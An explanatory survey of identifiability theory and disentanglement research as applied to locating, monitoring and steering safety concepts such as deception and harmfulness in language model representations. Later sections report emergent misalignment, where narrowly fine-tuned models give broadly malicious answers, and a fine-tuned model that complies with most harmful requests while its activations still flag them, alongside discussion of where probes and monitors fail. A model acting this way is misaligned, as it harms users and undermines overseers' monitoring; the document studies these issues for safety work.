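Suppose texts vary in three independent, normally distributed factors (deception, politeness and formality), and labels force the first dimension of the representation to equal deception. The labels rule out rotations that mix deception with politeness, but not rotations that mix politeness with formality, so the theorem still applies to those two factors. Mixing them does no harm if the developer only wants to find or remove deception.

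A less obvious kind of mixing also fits the labels. The representation can keep politeness and formality as they are in honest texts but rotate them by 90 degrees in deceptive ones. At any level of deception, the rotated pair is still two independent standard normals, so the three dimensions remain independent and the distribution of texts is unchanged. But the second dimension encodes politeness in honest texts and formality, with its sign reversed, in deceptive ones.

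If an operator took a deceptive text and set its first dimension to "honest", the decoder would interpret the other two incorrectly, changing the text's politeness and formality too. Probes would not reveal the problem, because the first dimension predicts deception perfectly and the other two carry no information about it. Labels can therefore determine where a concept is encoded without determining what happens when someone changes it. To rule out such side effects, a developer must either assume more about how the network uses its dimensions or test the intervention directly.

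### What next-token prediction determines

A language model does receive something like a label at every position, namely the next token (a word or part of a word). This gives theorists more to work with. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, study models that compute the probability of a next token y after a text x as

p(y|x) ∝ exp(f(x)·g(y))

where f(x) is the final representation of the text and g(y) is a vector for the token. The log ratio of two tokens' probabilities is then linear in the representation:

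log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

If the differences between token vectors span all d dimensions, d of these ratios give enough linear equations to solve for f(x). A second model of the same size that makes identical predictions has the same ratios, so its representation must be M f(x), where M is an invertible matrix that is the same for every text. Roeder and colleagues proved this in 2021. The bending functions of Theorem 1 are impossible at this layer because they would change the predictions.

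Marconato and colleagues dropped the requirements that the models have the same size and that the token vectors span every dimension. The representations of two models with identical predictions are then guaranteed to be linearly related only in the part that affects the output, and the rest can be distorted arbitrarily. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that a perfect token predictor's representation can still vary in directions that its token vectors don't capture, so a good prediction score does not constrain those directions.

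Within the part that does affect the output, certain linear properties hold for all models with the same predictions or for none. For example, suppose a linear probe on a text's representation reproduces the probabilities that the model would answer "yes" or "no" if the text were followed by the question "Is this text deceptive?" Under the theorem's conditions, a similar probe then exists for every model with the same predictions. This is reassuring for monitoring, but the probe recovers only what the model would answer, which may be false.

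A linear map need not preserve lengths or angles, and ablation depends on angles. Take the earlier example in which deception adds (1, 0) to the representation, finance adds (0.6, 0.8), and the finance reading is the dot product with (0.6, 0.8). The matrix M with rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) leaves deception at (1, 0) but moves finance to (0, 1). If the vector for the finance reading changes to (0.6, 1) to compensate, every reading stays the same. The models differ once somebody ablates (1, 0):

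| Text | Finance reading in both models | After ablation, original model | After ablation, transformed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| deceptive, not finance | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| honest, finance | 1 | 0.64 | 1 |
| deceptive, finance | 1.6 | 0.64 | 1 |

So two models with identical outputs can respond differently to the same safety intervention, and we could not predict from their outputs alone which model would have the side effect.

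In this example, we can avoid the problem by measuring deception with the probe (1, −0.75) and subtracting the reading times (1, 0). The finance reading then stays at 1 in both models. But this requires a probe whose reading is unaffected by every other concept, and in superposition, where concepts outnumber dimensions, such a probe may not exist.

Nelson and colleagues extended the theory to intermediate layers, where most steering happens. They proved that if a model's outputs are identifiable, its earlier representations are nearly identifiable up to a rigid map (a rotation, reflection or shift). Rigid maps preserve angles, so ablation would have nearly the same side effects in every training run. The closeness of the match depends on how much the later layers stretch or compress distances, which is hard to measure in a large network.

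Nelson and colleagues also compared two independently trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model from 2023. The average mismatch between the copies' representations was 15% of the diameter of the representation space after the best rigid map, and 13% after the best linear map. For one pair of masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of images, the mismatch after a linear map was less than 4%. A 13% mismatch seems large for transferring a precise intervention from one copy to the other, though they call the Pythia alignment excellent.

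Some mismatch is unsurprising, because the theorems assume that models make exactly the same predictions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs pairs of models whose predictions are very close in KL divergence but whose representations are highly dissimilar. Real models also lack the capacity to match the true distribution of text. But Marconato and colleagues note that researchers regularly observe parallel directions that the theory doesn't guarantee, so architecture or training probably narrows the possible representations further.

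Even perfect agreement between training runs would not determine which axes to use. Nelson and colleagues call such agreement *statistical identifiability*, and use *structural identifiability* for representations that recover the factors behind the data. ICA can select axes without labels, and it closed 25% of the gap between matching the Pythia copies dimension by dimension and matching them with the best rigid map. But it selects statistically independent directions, and deception may not be one of them. Every training run could produce the same direction mixing deception with fiction, and a developer would need labelled texts to detect the mixture.

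## What different kinds of supervision make possible

Labels for deception can determine where a network encodes it, but changing that encoding can still have side effects, as happened with politeness and formality in the earlier example. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two properties that explain this. A dimension is *consistent* with a factor if holding the dimension fixed also holds the factor fixed, even when other dimensions change. It is *restricted* to the factor if changing that dimension alone leaves every other factor unchanged. A dimension disentangles the factor only if it has both properties. Roughly, a monitor depends on consistency and steering depends on restrictiveness.

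The proof that labels don't guarantee restrictiveness uses three factors: an angle and the two coordinates of a point that is equally likely to fall anywhere in a disc. A learned model can store the angle correctly in its first dimension but rotate the point by that angle before producing its output. A disc looks the same after any rotation, so this model produces exactly the right data with the right labels for the angle. In this model, the code (0°, 0.8, 0) puts the point at (0.8, 0). Setting the first dimension to 90° moves the point to (0, 0.8), so an operator who wants to change only the angle changes all three factors.

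The same counterexample applies to supervision from pairs of examples that share a factor's value, and from judgements about which of two examples has more of the factor. Like labels, these guarantee only consistency. Pairs that differ in a single factor guarantee restrictiveness but not consistency. For example, a dimension could rise with deception in texts about finance and fall with it in all other texts. Changing that dimension would affect only deception, but no single threshold on it would identify deceptive texts on every subject.

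Consistency and restrictiveness tend to occur together in practice. Shu and colleagues trained 864 image generators on 3DShapes and found that scores for the two properties were strongly correlated, even though the supervision for each model targeted only one of them. The supervision can't explain this, so the correlation must come from the models' inductive biases. Shu and colleagues think the correlation led many researchers to believe that labelling a factor is enough to disentangle it. Nobody knows why these biases produce it, so it is a poor thing to rely on in a language model.

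### Pairs that share some of their factors

Two nearby frames of a video usually share most factors, and nobody has to label them. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) proved in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* that such pairs can be enough to recover independent factors, up to their order and a separate rescaling of each. The learner must know how many factors change in each pair, but not which ones. Pairs help because a dimension that mixes size with colour changes whenever either does, so the mixed code has too few dimensions that stay fixed.

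The theorem also requires that, for every factor, two randomly drawn pairs can have that factor as the only one unchanged in both. So with ten factors, at least five must change in every pair, which is a lot for two nearby frames.

Their practical method, Ada-GVAE, doesn't require the number of changes as an input. It encodes both images and measures how much the two posteriors differ in each dimension. It treats a dimension as shared if its difference is below the midpoint between the smallest and largest differences. If four dimensions differ by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 3.0, the cut-off is 1.55 and only the last counts as changed. The method then averages the two posteriors in the shared dimensions before decoding, so the model can store only one value there for both images.

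Locatello and colleagues compared 6,000 models trained on pairs with 9,000 unsupervised ones, on five data sets that included photographs of a real robot arm. The adaptive methods consistently scored higher, and they remained competitive even when the unsupervised models were selected using full labels. Reconstruction loss on the pairs was good enough to choose among training runs, which removes the need for the labels that made the unsupervised methods impractical. Scores were best when few factors changed, the opposite of what the theorem's condition would suggest. The experimenters made the pairs artificially by resampling known factors.

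One of their tests is a warning for anyone who writes pairs by hand. For each pair, they gave an older method, GVAE, the name of one factor that had changed, though others might have changed too. This correct but incomplete information lowered GVAE's scores because the method assumes that nothing else changed. Scores fell more on data sets with more factors, and text has far more factors than any of those data sets.

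### An extra variable observed with each example

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, used a different kind of information, an auxiliary variable u that accompanies each example. It can be a time index, the history of a time series or almost anything else on record. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, built this into a VAE, which they called iVAE, by making the prior depend on u:

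p(z|u) = ∏ p(zᵢ|u)

The formula states conditional independence. The factors may depend on one another overall, but they must be independent among examples with the same u.

Suppose u is the year of a photograph, and size and colour are independent and normally distributed within each year. In the first year both have variance 1, so we cannot detect a 45-degree rotation of the two factors from the data. In the second year size has variance 4 and colour still has variance 1. The rotated factors then each have variance 2.5, and their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. Their correlation is therefore 0.6, which violates conditional independence, so the rotation can be detected.

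The variability condition specifies how much u has to change the distributions. If k parameters of each of n factors can change, the learner needs nk + 1 values of u, and the differences between the parameters they produce must be linearly independent. Five factors with changing means and variances need 11 values. A yes-or-no label such as "deceptive" has two values, which is enough for one factor with one changing parameter. If the factors are normal with fixed variance and u shifts only their means, rotations remain undetectable however many values u takes.

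When the conditions hold, iVAE recovers each factor up to order and rescaling. Khemakhem and colleagues tested it on synthetic time series with five factors and 40 segments of 1,000 samples each, using the segment number as u. They matched each learned dimension to a true factor and averaged the correlations to get the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). iVAE scored above 95%, while an ordinary VAE, β-VAE and β-TCVAE failed to recover the factors.

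"Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA" compares iVAE with an earlier method that learns by classifying which segment of the data each sample came from. When one observed variable was enough to identify the segment, the earlier method classified accurately without separating the factors. A deception classifier could likewise be accurate without isolating deception, by detecting some superficial mark of the deceptive examples.

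Language poses two further difficulties. The published paper claimed that the guarantee extends to discrete observations, such as words. Khemakhem and colleagues found an error in the proof and withdrew the claim, although their experiments suggest that recovery is possible. The encoder also receives u as an input, which probably explains why Clapham and colleagues could read the label from nearly every unused dimension of such models. Clean deletion would require a factor's label to be confined to one place, and recovering the factor doesn't ensure this.

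### A few labels, some of them wrong

The easiest remedy may be to label a few examples. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained over 52,000 models on four image data sets, with labels for only 100 or 1,000 images. They compared two ways to use the labels. In the first, they trained VAEs without labels and then used the labels to pick the best run. In the second, they added a term to the training loss that pushes each latent dimension towards its factor's label, and held back a tenth of the labels to pick the best run.

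Both methods worked with 100 labels. Training on the labels was usually better, and the table shows how often it did better when Locatello and colleagues compared the two methods on a randomly chosen metric and data set.

| Type of label, 100 images | Trials in which training on labels won |
|---|---|
| Exact | 70.5% |
| Coarse, at most five values per factor | 64.8% |
| Noisy, each value with a 10% chance of being random | 67.5% |
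| Partial, only two factors labelled | 50.0% |

With 1,000 partly labelled images, training on the labels did better than the other use of them 62.6% of the time. Figures like this compare two uses of the same labels, so they don't show how much imprecise labels reduce performance. The disentanglement scores changed little when the labels were imprecise.

The study recommends labelling many factors coarsely over labelling a few precisely. The safety proposals Sparse Concept Anchoring and gradient routing do the reverse, using labels for a few chosen concepts on part of the data. The study's metrics also assess all the factors together, so they don't test whether one labelled factor is separate from everything else.

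The noise was random, unlike the mistakes people would make when labeling deception. Suppose deception adds (1, 0) to a representation and fiction adds (0, 1), and that each occurs in half of all texts, independently of the other. With correct labels, the mean difference between deceptive and honest texts is (1, 0). If an annotator flips 10% of labels at random, the difference shrinks to (0.8, 0) but keeps the same direction.

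Suppose another annotator also gets 10% of labels wrong, but every mistake is honest fiction marked as deceptive. The mean difference becomes (0.83, 0.21), which is tilted 14 degrees towards fiction. More labels from the same annotator would only make the estimate of this tilted direction more precise. A test set labeled by that annotator would not expose the problem, because it would contain the same kind of mistake. In practice, the concept in the network would be "deceptive, or fiction that looks deceptive to this annotator".

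What a network learns therefore depends partly on who supplies the labels. An annotator can often check whether a statement is false, but whether it is deceptive depends on what the speaker believed, which the text may not reveal. If the annotator labels falsehood instead, the network will learn to count honest mistakes as deception. If a language model does the labelling, its blind spots become part of the concept, and these may be hardest to notice when a model from the same family is later inspected.

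### Interventions on one factor at a time

Causal representation learning tries to recover factors that may cause one another, often with data from experiments. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) considers an intervention that fixes one factor at a set value while the others continue to vary. Selecting only the images with a particular background colour also counts as such an intervention, so a physical experiment isn't required.

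Their main proof assumes that the true factors produce the observation through a polynomial of known degree, and that the learned decoder is a polynomial of the same degree. The learned code must then be a linear function of the true factors plus a constant. For example, with one factor and degree two, if the code were quadratic in the factor, the decoder would square it and produce a degree-four term, which the true polynomial doesn't contain.

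The intervention removes the remaining mixing. The learner looks for a dimension ẑₖ that stays constant throughout the intervened data. By the previous step, it has the form

ẑₖ = a·z₋ᵢ + e zᵢ + b

where zᵢ is the fixed factor and z₋ᵢ stands for all the others. The others still vary freely, so ẑₖ can stay constant only if a = 0. The dimension therefore encodes zᵢ alone, up to a shift and scale. This argument needs no assumption that the factors are independent, and the learner doesn't need to know the value at which the experimenter fixed zᵢ.

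This is attractive for a safety team because it needs only one intervention on one concept, but it yields consistency without restrictiveness. For example, the code ẑ₁ = z₁, ẑ₂ = z₁ + z₂ passes the test for an intervention on z₁, but if an operator raises ẑ₁ by 1 and leaves ẑ₂ alone, z₂ falls by 1. Intervening on every factor would solve this, but the work required grows with the number of factors.

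In simulations with six or ten factors and one intervention on each, the MCC rose from between 60 and 80% to between 95 and 100%. Rendered images of two balls don't fit the polynomial assumption. The factors there were the balls' four coordinates, and one intervention on each gave an MCC of only 33 to 43%. Five interventions per coordinate raised it to between 77 and 88%, and nine, which require 36 separate data sets, raised it little further.

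Later proofs relax the assumption about how factors produce data. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) covers two causal factors with one intervention on each, even when it is unknown which intervention targeted which factor. For larger numbers of factors, *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (2023) allows any form of mixing but requires two interventions per factor. Several other results in the overview *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) also require interventions on every latent factor, which seems infeasible for the thousands of concepts in a language model. Even when the factors are identifiable up to order and scale, the resulting causal model can misrepresent the interventions, as a case constructed in *What is causal about causal models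 and representations?* (2025) shows.

To intervene on deception, a developer could instruct a model to lie in response to a randomly chosen half of a set of prompts, which would prevent any link between deception and the subject of the prompt. But the model would lie only when instructed to, so deceiving and obeying that instruction would be inseparable in the data. The developer probably cares most about deception that nobody asked for.

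### Honest and deceptive versions of a text

Researchers who steer language models mostly use pairs of contrasting texts. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes the mean difference between the two sides as a common choice of steering direction. Ideal pairs, in which the two texts differ only in honesty, would be unusually good supervision in the terms of Shu and colleagues. The label on each text would provide consistency, and the absence of other differences within a pair would provide restrictiveness.

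Paired texts nearly always differ in more than the intended concept. If every deceptive text also sounds more confident than its honest partner, the mean difference is the sum of a deception vector and a confidence vector, and collecting more pairs of the same kind will never separate them. According to *AutoLexSteer* (2026), most work on steering relies on hand-designed contrasts, typically question-and-answer templates, and earlier research found that these can capture shortcuts. Isolating a concept is difficult even in simple grammar. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) used word pairs that differ in gender, number, comparison, tense or negation, and found average correlations above 0.86 between the differences within each category, but it still describes ensuring that such pairs isolate one clear concept as "non-trivial".

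Honesty is harder to isolate with paired texts than tense because it is a relation between a statement and a belief. To turn an honest text into a deceptive one, a writer must change either what the speaker asserts or the context that shows what the speaker believes. Under a rule from Shu and colleagues, if one set of pairs changes factors A and B, and another changes A and C, training on both guarantees restrictiveness for A alone. One could therefore combine pairs that change honesty and assertion with pairs that change honesty and context. The rule held in five of six cases in their image experiments, and they traced the exception to a training setting. The method would fail to isolate honesty if the pairs in both sets also changed something unnoticed, such as confidence.

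### Pairs that differ in several concepts

An alternative is to let several things change and have the learner separate them. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that standard steering methods don't address whether the data determine a unique direction. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which the data do determine one.

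One method trains an autoencoder on the difference between the activations for two texts. Whatever the texts share cancels out, and under the linear representation hypothesis, the difference is the sum of one vector for each concept that changed. The autoencoder must reconstruct this difference using as few active dimensions as possible. If a third of the pairs differ only in honesty, a third only in tone and a third in both, a code with one dimension per concept uses an average of 1.33 active dimensions per pair, while a code that mixes the concepts generally uses two. Training therefore favours the code that keeps the concepts separate.

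The guarantee requires that the varying concepts not outnumber the dimensions of the representation and that their vectors be linearly independent. For any two concepts, some data pairs must change one without the other. The size of the changes must also vary continuously, which, as stated, would rule out a strictly yes-or-no concept. Under these conditions, each column of the decoder is a steering vector for one concept, up to order and scale.

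Joshi and colleagues tested the method mainly on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from 2024. The table gives MCC scores, where 1 is perfect. GemmaScope is a collection of sparse autoencoders trained on individual activations, with no such guarantee. The linear probe had direct access to the labels.

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in two languages | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
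| Words with correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA (truthful answers) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The method did best on single words, where its assumptions are most plausible. Its lead over GemmaScope on refusal was well within the variation between runs, and a probe trained with labels scored far higher on both sycophancy and refusal. A high probe score shows only that a concept is decodable, but the comparison suggests that labels are still worth having for the concepts safety researchers care about.

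Steering was generally more accurate when MCC was higher. A vector that the method learned for switching occupation words from English to French also worked on words for household objects. However, when Joshi and colleagues gave the autoencoder more dimensions than there were varying concepts, MCC fell substantially while steering accuracy rose. Identifying the concepts may therefore matter less for steering than the theory implies.

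They also suggest that one could pair any two prompts at random, but the tests on sycophancy, refusal and truthfulness used benchmarks with ready-made contrasting pairs. Two random documents differ in so many ways that the varying concepts could easily outnumber the dimensions. Matching vectors to concepts at the end also requires some labels, unless somebody tries each vector and reads the results. To find the column for gender in a set of biographies, they chose the one that correlated best with the gender labels.

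This method cannot find a concept that never changes within a pair, because the concept cancels out of every difference. Shu and colleagues group factors that nobody can label into one extra variable, and their weaker guarantee allows that variable to change whenever somebody changes a labelled factor. A developer who labels deception, politeness and formality could therefore be guaranteed that turning deception down won't affect the other two, but not that it won't make the model less willing to report bad news.

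## When the concepts are correlated

Most of the methods and proofs so far assume that the factors are independent, either across all the data or among examples that share a recorded variable. The benchmark images satisfy this assumption because the people who rendered them used every combination of size, colour and position equally often. Concepts in text may not be independent. For example, deceptive writing is often persuasive, and almost everything written about hazardous biology is technical. Researchers still often assume independence because a model can be trained towards it without labels, for example with a total correlation penalty.

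Suppose deception (c₁) and persuasiveness (c₂) each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8, and training forces the dimensions of the representation to be uncorrelated. If the first dimension encodes deception exactly, so that z₁ = c₁, the second must drop everything about persuasiveness that deception predicts:

z₂ = c₂ − 0.8c₁

variance of z₂ = 1 + 0.64 − 2(0.8)(0.8) = 0.36

The second dimension keeps only 36% of the variance and now measures how persuasive a text is for its level of deception. A text with persuasiveness c₂ = 1 gets z₂ = 1 if its deception is 0, but z₂ = 0.2 if its deception is 1. To recover persuasiveness, a decoder must compute z₂ + 0.8z₁, so an operator who lowers z₁ by 1 also lowers persuasiveness by 0.8, and the penalty has tied together the concepts it was supposed to separate. If the loss is split evenly, each dimension loses 20% of its concept's variance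 and both remain mixed. The same worry applies to the independence loss of Steerling-8B, a language model that makes its predictions through named concepts.

A VAE has this problem even without an extra penalty, because its prior already treats the dimensions as independent. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) proved that when the true factors are dependent, a model with such a prior can match the data perfectly only if its representation is entangled. A disentangled model would generate too many of the rare combinations, such as very deceptive but unpersuasive texts. Under the impossibility theorem, disentangled and entangled models can fit the data equally well, but here the disentangled model fits worse, so training favors entangled ones.

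### Models trained on correlated images

Träuble and colleagues trained 2,880 models without labels, using the six methods from the 12,000-model study. In most of the training sets, they correlated one pair of factors. In one version of 3DShapes, for example, larger objects tended to appear at larger viewing angles. They then scored each pair of factors on how hard the two were to separate in the representation. At the strongest correlation in 3DShapes, the correlated pair scored 0.38, while the median for the other pairs was 0.09. The gap was much smaller on dSprites (0.17 against 0.13) and on images of a robot arm (0.20 against 0.16). Standard disentanglement metrics, which cover all the factors at once, did not reveal the problem.

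When models were trained on data in which object size and angle were strongly correlated, one dimension typically changed both together, and a second encoded small departures from that pattern. The model examined most closely could still reconstruct large objects at small angles, a combination that never occurred in training, so it had kept both factors but had not encoded them in separate dimensions.

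A small number of labels can repair much of that damage. Träuble and colleagues found the two dimensions that best predicted the linked factors, fitted a linear regression from those dimensions to a few labels, and replaced the dimensions with the regression's predictions. At the strongest correlation, 100 labels lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.17, and 10,000 labels lowered it only to 0.15, which left the linked factors about twice as entangled as the other pairs. At the next-strongest correlation, which was moderate, 100 labels lowered the score from 0.26 to 0.10, close to the other pairs' 0.08. The method also fails when no two dimensions isolate the correlation, which seems likely in a language model with thousands of dimensions.

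Training on pairs of images that differed in one factor worked better, often giving a perfect disentanglement score regardless of the correlation. The pairs themselves followed the correlation, so an object could change size only as far as its viewing angle allowed. Most of the changes were therefore tiny, but they showed the learner one factor changing on its own. For deception, writing such pairs is still the hard part.

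### Weaker requirements than independence

Cows usually stand on grass, but a cow on sand is possible. In *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022), Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues proposed requiring only that every combination of factor values be possible, however rare. They call this property factorised support.

Two correlated factors that each range from −1 to 1 can still fill the square from the earlier ICA example, even if most of the data lie near its diagonal. Mixing them with a 45-degree rotation turns the square into a diamond. Each dimension of the mixed code then reaches 1.41, so their separate ranges allow (1.41, 1.41), but the nearest code that any input can produce is (0.71, 0.71), a distance of 1 away. The training penalty is the largest such gap, known as the Hausdorff distance. It is 1 for the mixed code and 0 for the original, regardless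 of the correlation. In practice, Roth and colleagues estimate it from batches of data, one pair of dimensions at a time.

On 3DShapes with independent factors, adding this penalty to β-VAE raised the median disentanglement score from 70.7 to 91.2 out of 100. When one factor was correlated with all the others, the penalty raised the score from 38.0 to 63.5. On dSprites, the equivalent increase was from 11.4 to 15.8, which is still a poor score. Like earlier methods, Roth and colleagues' method relies on the architecture's inductive biases to find the right factors, so the penalty removes a harmful pressure but does not guarantee that the model will find them.

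Their assumption also fails for some concepts a safety team might choose. For example, no text can be about hazardous biology without being about biology. If a developer gave each of these concepts its own dimension, the penalty would push the representation to make room for that impossible combination.

With labels, a developer can use a more precise requirement. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the dimensions be independent among examples that share a value of c₁, and also among examples that share a value of c₂. The ideal code (c₁, c₂) passes because one of its dimensions is constant within each group. The uncorrelated code from the earlier example fails because, among texts with the same persuasiveness, z₂ equals a constant minus 0.8z₁, so each dimension determines the other.

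Funke and colleagues worked out a linear case with labels for both concepts, some noise in the observations and the same correlation of 0.8. The table gives the share of the concepts' variance that each solution explains.

| Training objective | Correlated data | Uncorrelated data |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Labels and independent dimensions | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Labels and conditionally independent dimensions | 90.9% | 90.9% |

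A model trained only on labels uses each concept to help guess the other when the data is noisy, so its accuracy drops once the correlation disappears. Requiring full independence lowers accuracy with or without the correlation. Requiring conditional independence instead lowers accuracy by one percentage point on the correlated data, but makes the model robust to the correlation disappearing.

The same pattern appeared with photographs of faces in which most of the men were smiling and most of the women were not. A classifier trained only on labels failed to recognise unsmiling men in 49% of cases, compared with 25% when training enforced conditional independence. However, Funke and colleagues' training method requires the developer to know in advance which correlations the model should ignore, and it handles only concepts with discrete values.

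### How entangled safety concepts are in language models

Ordinary language models are trained without an independence penalty, so we can't infer from the image results how they will behave. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for directions specific to safety in five Llama and Qwen models of up to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted the parameters of each base model from those of its aligned version and found the main directions of the difference. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on new data and kept only the part of each new update that lay in those directions.

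Keeping these directions made both harmful and mathematics updates more effective than keeping the same number of random directions. If the directions were specific to safety, they should have mattered more for harmful training than for mathematics. The table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model after training on 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful examples. Another model rated harmfulness from 1 to 5.

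| Part of the update kept | Mathematics accuracy | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 1.55 |
| Half the directions, chosen at random | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| Half the directions, the main alignment ones | 0.55 | 1.80 |
| All | 0.60 | 2.16 |

Removing the main alignment directions from the update didn't help either. It reduced harmfulness about as fast as removing random directions did, but it reduced accuracy faster. Updates from harmful training also overlapped more with updates from mathematics training than with the original alignment update. A developer who filtered fine-tuning updates through these directions would limit how much the model learned, with little control over what it learned.

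Ponkshe and colleagues found a similar overlap in activations. The main directions of variation for two sets of harmful prompts sometimes overlapped less with each other than with those for mathematics prompts. They concluded that safety is not linearly separable, but this test can't establish that. Suppose activations for both harmful and harmless prompts vary along one direction with a standard deviation of 10. The two groups' means differ by 1 along a second direction, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each group. The first direction accounts for about 99% of the activations' squared size in both groups, so their main directions are identical. A probe along the second direction would still separate the groups by five standard deviations.

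Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, measured this kind of separation in 14 models, using 16 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, such as how to build an explosive device and how to build a birdhouse. The two kinds of request were typically 4 to 8 standard deviations apart in models with safety training, compared with 0.5 to 1.4 in base models and some models fine-tuned without it. The absolute figures are probably too high, because Messenger used the same few prompts to find the direction, choose the layer and measure the separation. The contrast between models is more informative, since the bias affects them all.

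Both findings can be true of the same model. Messenger measured whether harmfulness is decodable, while Ponkshe and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments tested whether the directions that matter for safety matter only for safety. As in the two-number example with deception and finance, a monitor can work in such a model, but deleting the concept would also affect others.

Even a monitor needs some caution here. One fine-tuned model in Messenger's set complied with 97% of harmful requests, although its activations still separated them from harmless ones by 5.45 standard deviations in the original direction. That separation no longer led the model to refuse.

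### Broad misalignment from narrow training

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned only to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they named emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect in GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on bad advice about subjects from health to car maintenance. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found a "toxic persona" direction that was active in every misaligned model they examined. Steering the original model along this direction caused misalignment, and steering misaligned models the opposite way suppressed their misalignment.

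People would list insecure code, bad medical advice and praise for dictators as separate concepts. These results suggest that the models handle them partly through one shared concept, something like the kind of character who is speaking. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced similar directions in four open-weight models to web text about villains and domination. Correlation in the training data could explain this. A villain in a story is usually deceitful, cruel and power-hungry at once, so encoding these traits together would help a network predict stories. Independently trained models may also share some internal mechanisms. According to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), activations at three shared locations can partly substitute for one another across fine-tuned models.

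*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tests the shared representation most directly. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model the same answers twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once as cautious. For each of four domains, the main differences in activation formed a four-dimensional subspace. The average overlap between these subspaces was 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, where random subspaces would score 0.0008.

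Nadaf then removed this shared structure from the activations throughout fine-tuning on harmful data. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. Adding the structure to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. But the removal also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was supposed to teach. That matters little when the behaviour is giving bad advice, but it shows that the subspace is involved in both the narrow behaviour and the broad misalignment. A model that could not represent a reckless speaker would presumably also be worse at writing one in fiction. Three edits that Nadaf made to the weights after fine-tuning left the misalignment in place.

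### Harmfulness and refusal

Safety concepts can be correlated without sharing a direction. Models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so harmfulness and refusal are strongly correlated. But in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models represent the two differently. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations cluster by whether the request is harmful, even when the model wrongly answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. At the last of the formatting tokens that follow the instruction, they cluster by whether the model will refuse.

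Zhao and colleagues tested whether the difference is causal by adding a question that asked whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The second result is ambiguous because "No" could either mean that the request is harmless or be the start of a refusal. When a reader of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* asked on the forum LessWrong what "refusal" meant in this test, the reply was that the refusal direction may just elicit refusal words.

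Later work supports the geometric finding better than the causal one. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that, in a multilingual model, the cosine between the harm direction and the change that accompanies refusal was no higher than 0.10 at any layer. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) gives a cosine of 0.16 for the open-weight model GPT-OSS. Steering along the harm direction changed 33% of the answers to the harm question in a Qwen model. In a Llama model it changed 23% at first, but none in a stricter comparison with a random direction. Refusal also does not always depend on harmfulness. It appeared to depend on harm in two of four models and on broader moral content in a third, while the fourth was unclear.

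Correlation between two concepts doesn't force a language model to merge them, though it tends to make a small VAE do so. The language model has thousands of dimensions and isn't trained to match a prior that treats them as independent. Keeping the concepts separate is also useful, because the model must represent what was asked before it determines a response.

### Whether "harmful" is a factor at all

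*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) describes harmfulness as a joint function of the text, the intent behind it and the context, including who has authorised the work. Analysing a malicious program during an authorised investigation and adapting it for an attack may involve nearly the same vocabulary. Harmfulness can't change while the text, intent and context stay fixed, so it is not itself a factor of variation.

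In a simplified example, half of all requests concern a dangerous topic, half are authorised, and authorisation is independent of topic. A request is harmful if its topic is dangerous and it is unauthorised. A quarter of requests are then harmful, and the correlation between harmfulness and dangerous topic is 0.58. Balancing the data can't remove this correlation, because harmful requests on safe topics don't exist. The assumption of factorised support fails for the same reason. The only remedy is to compare requests on the same topic.

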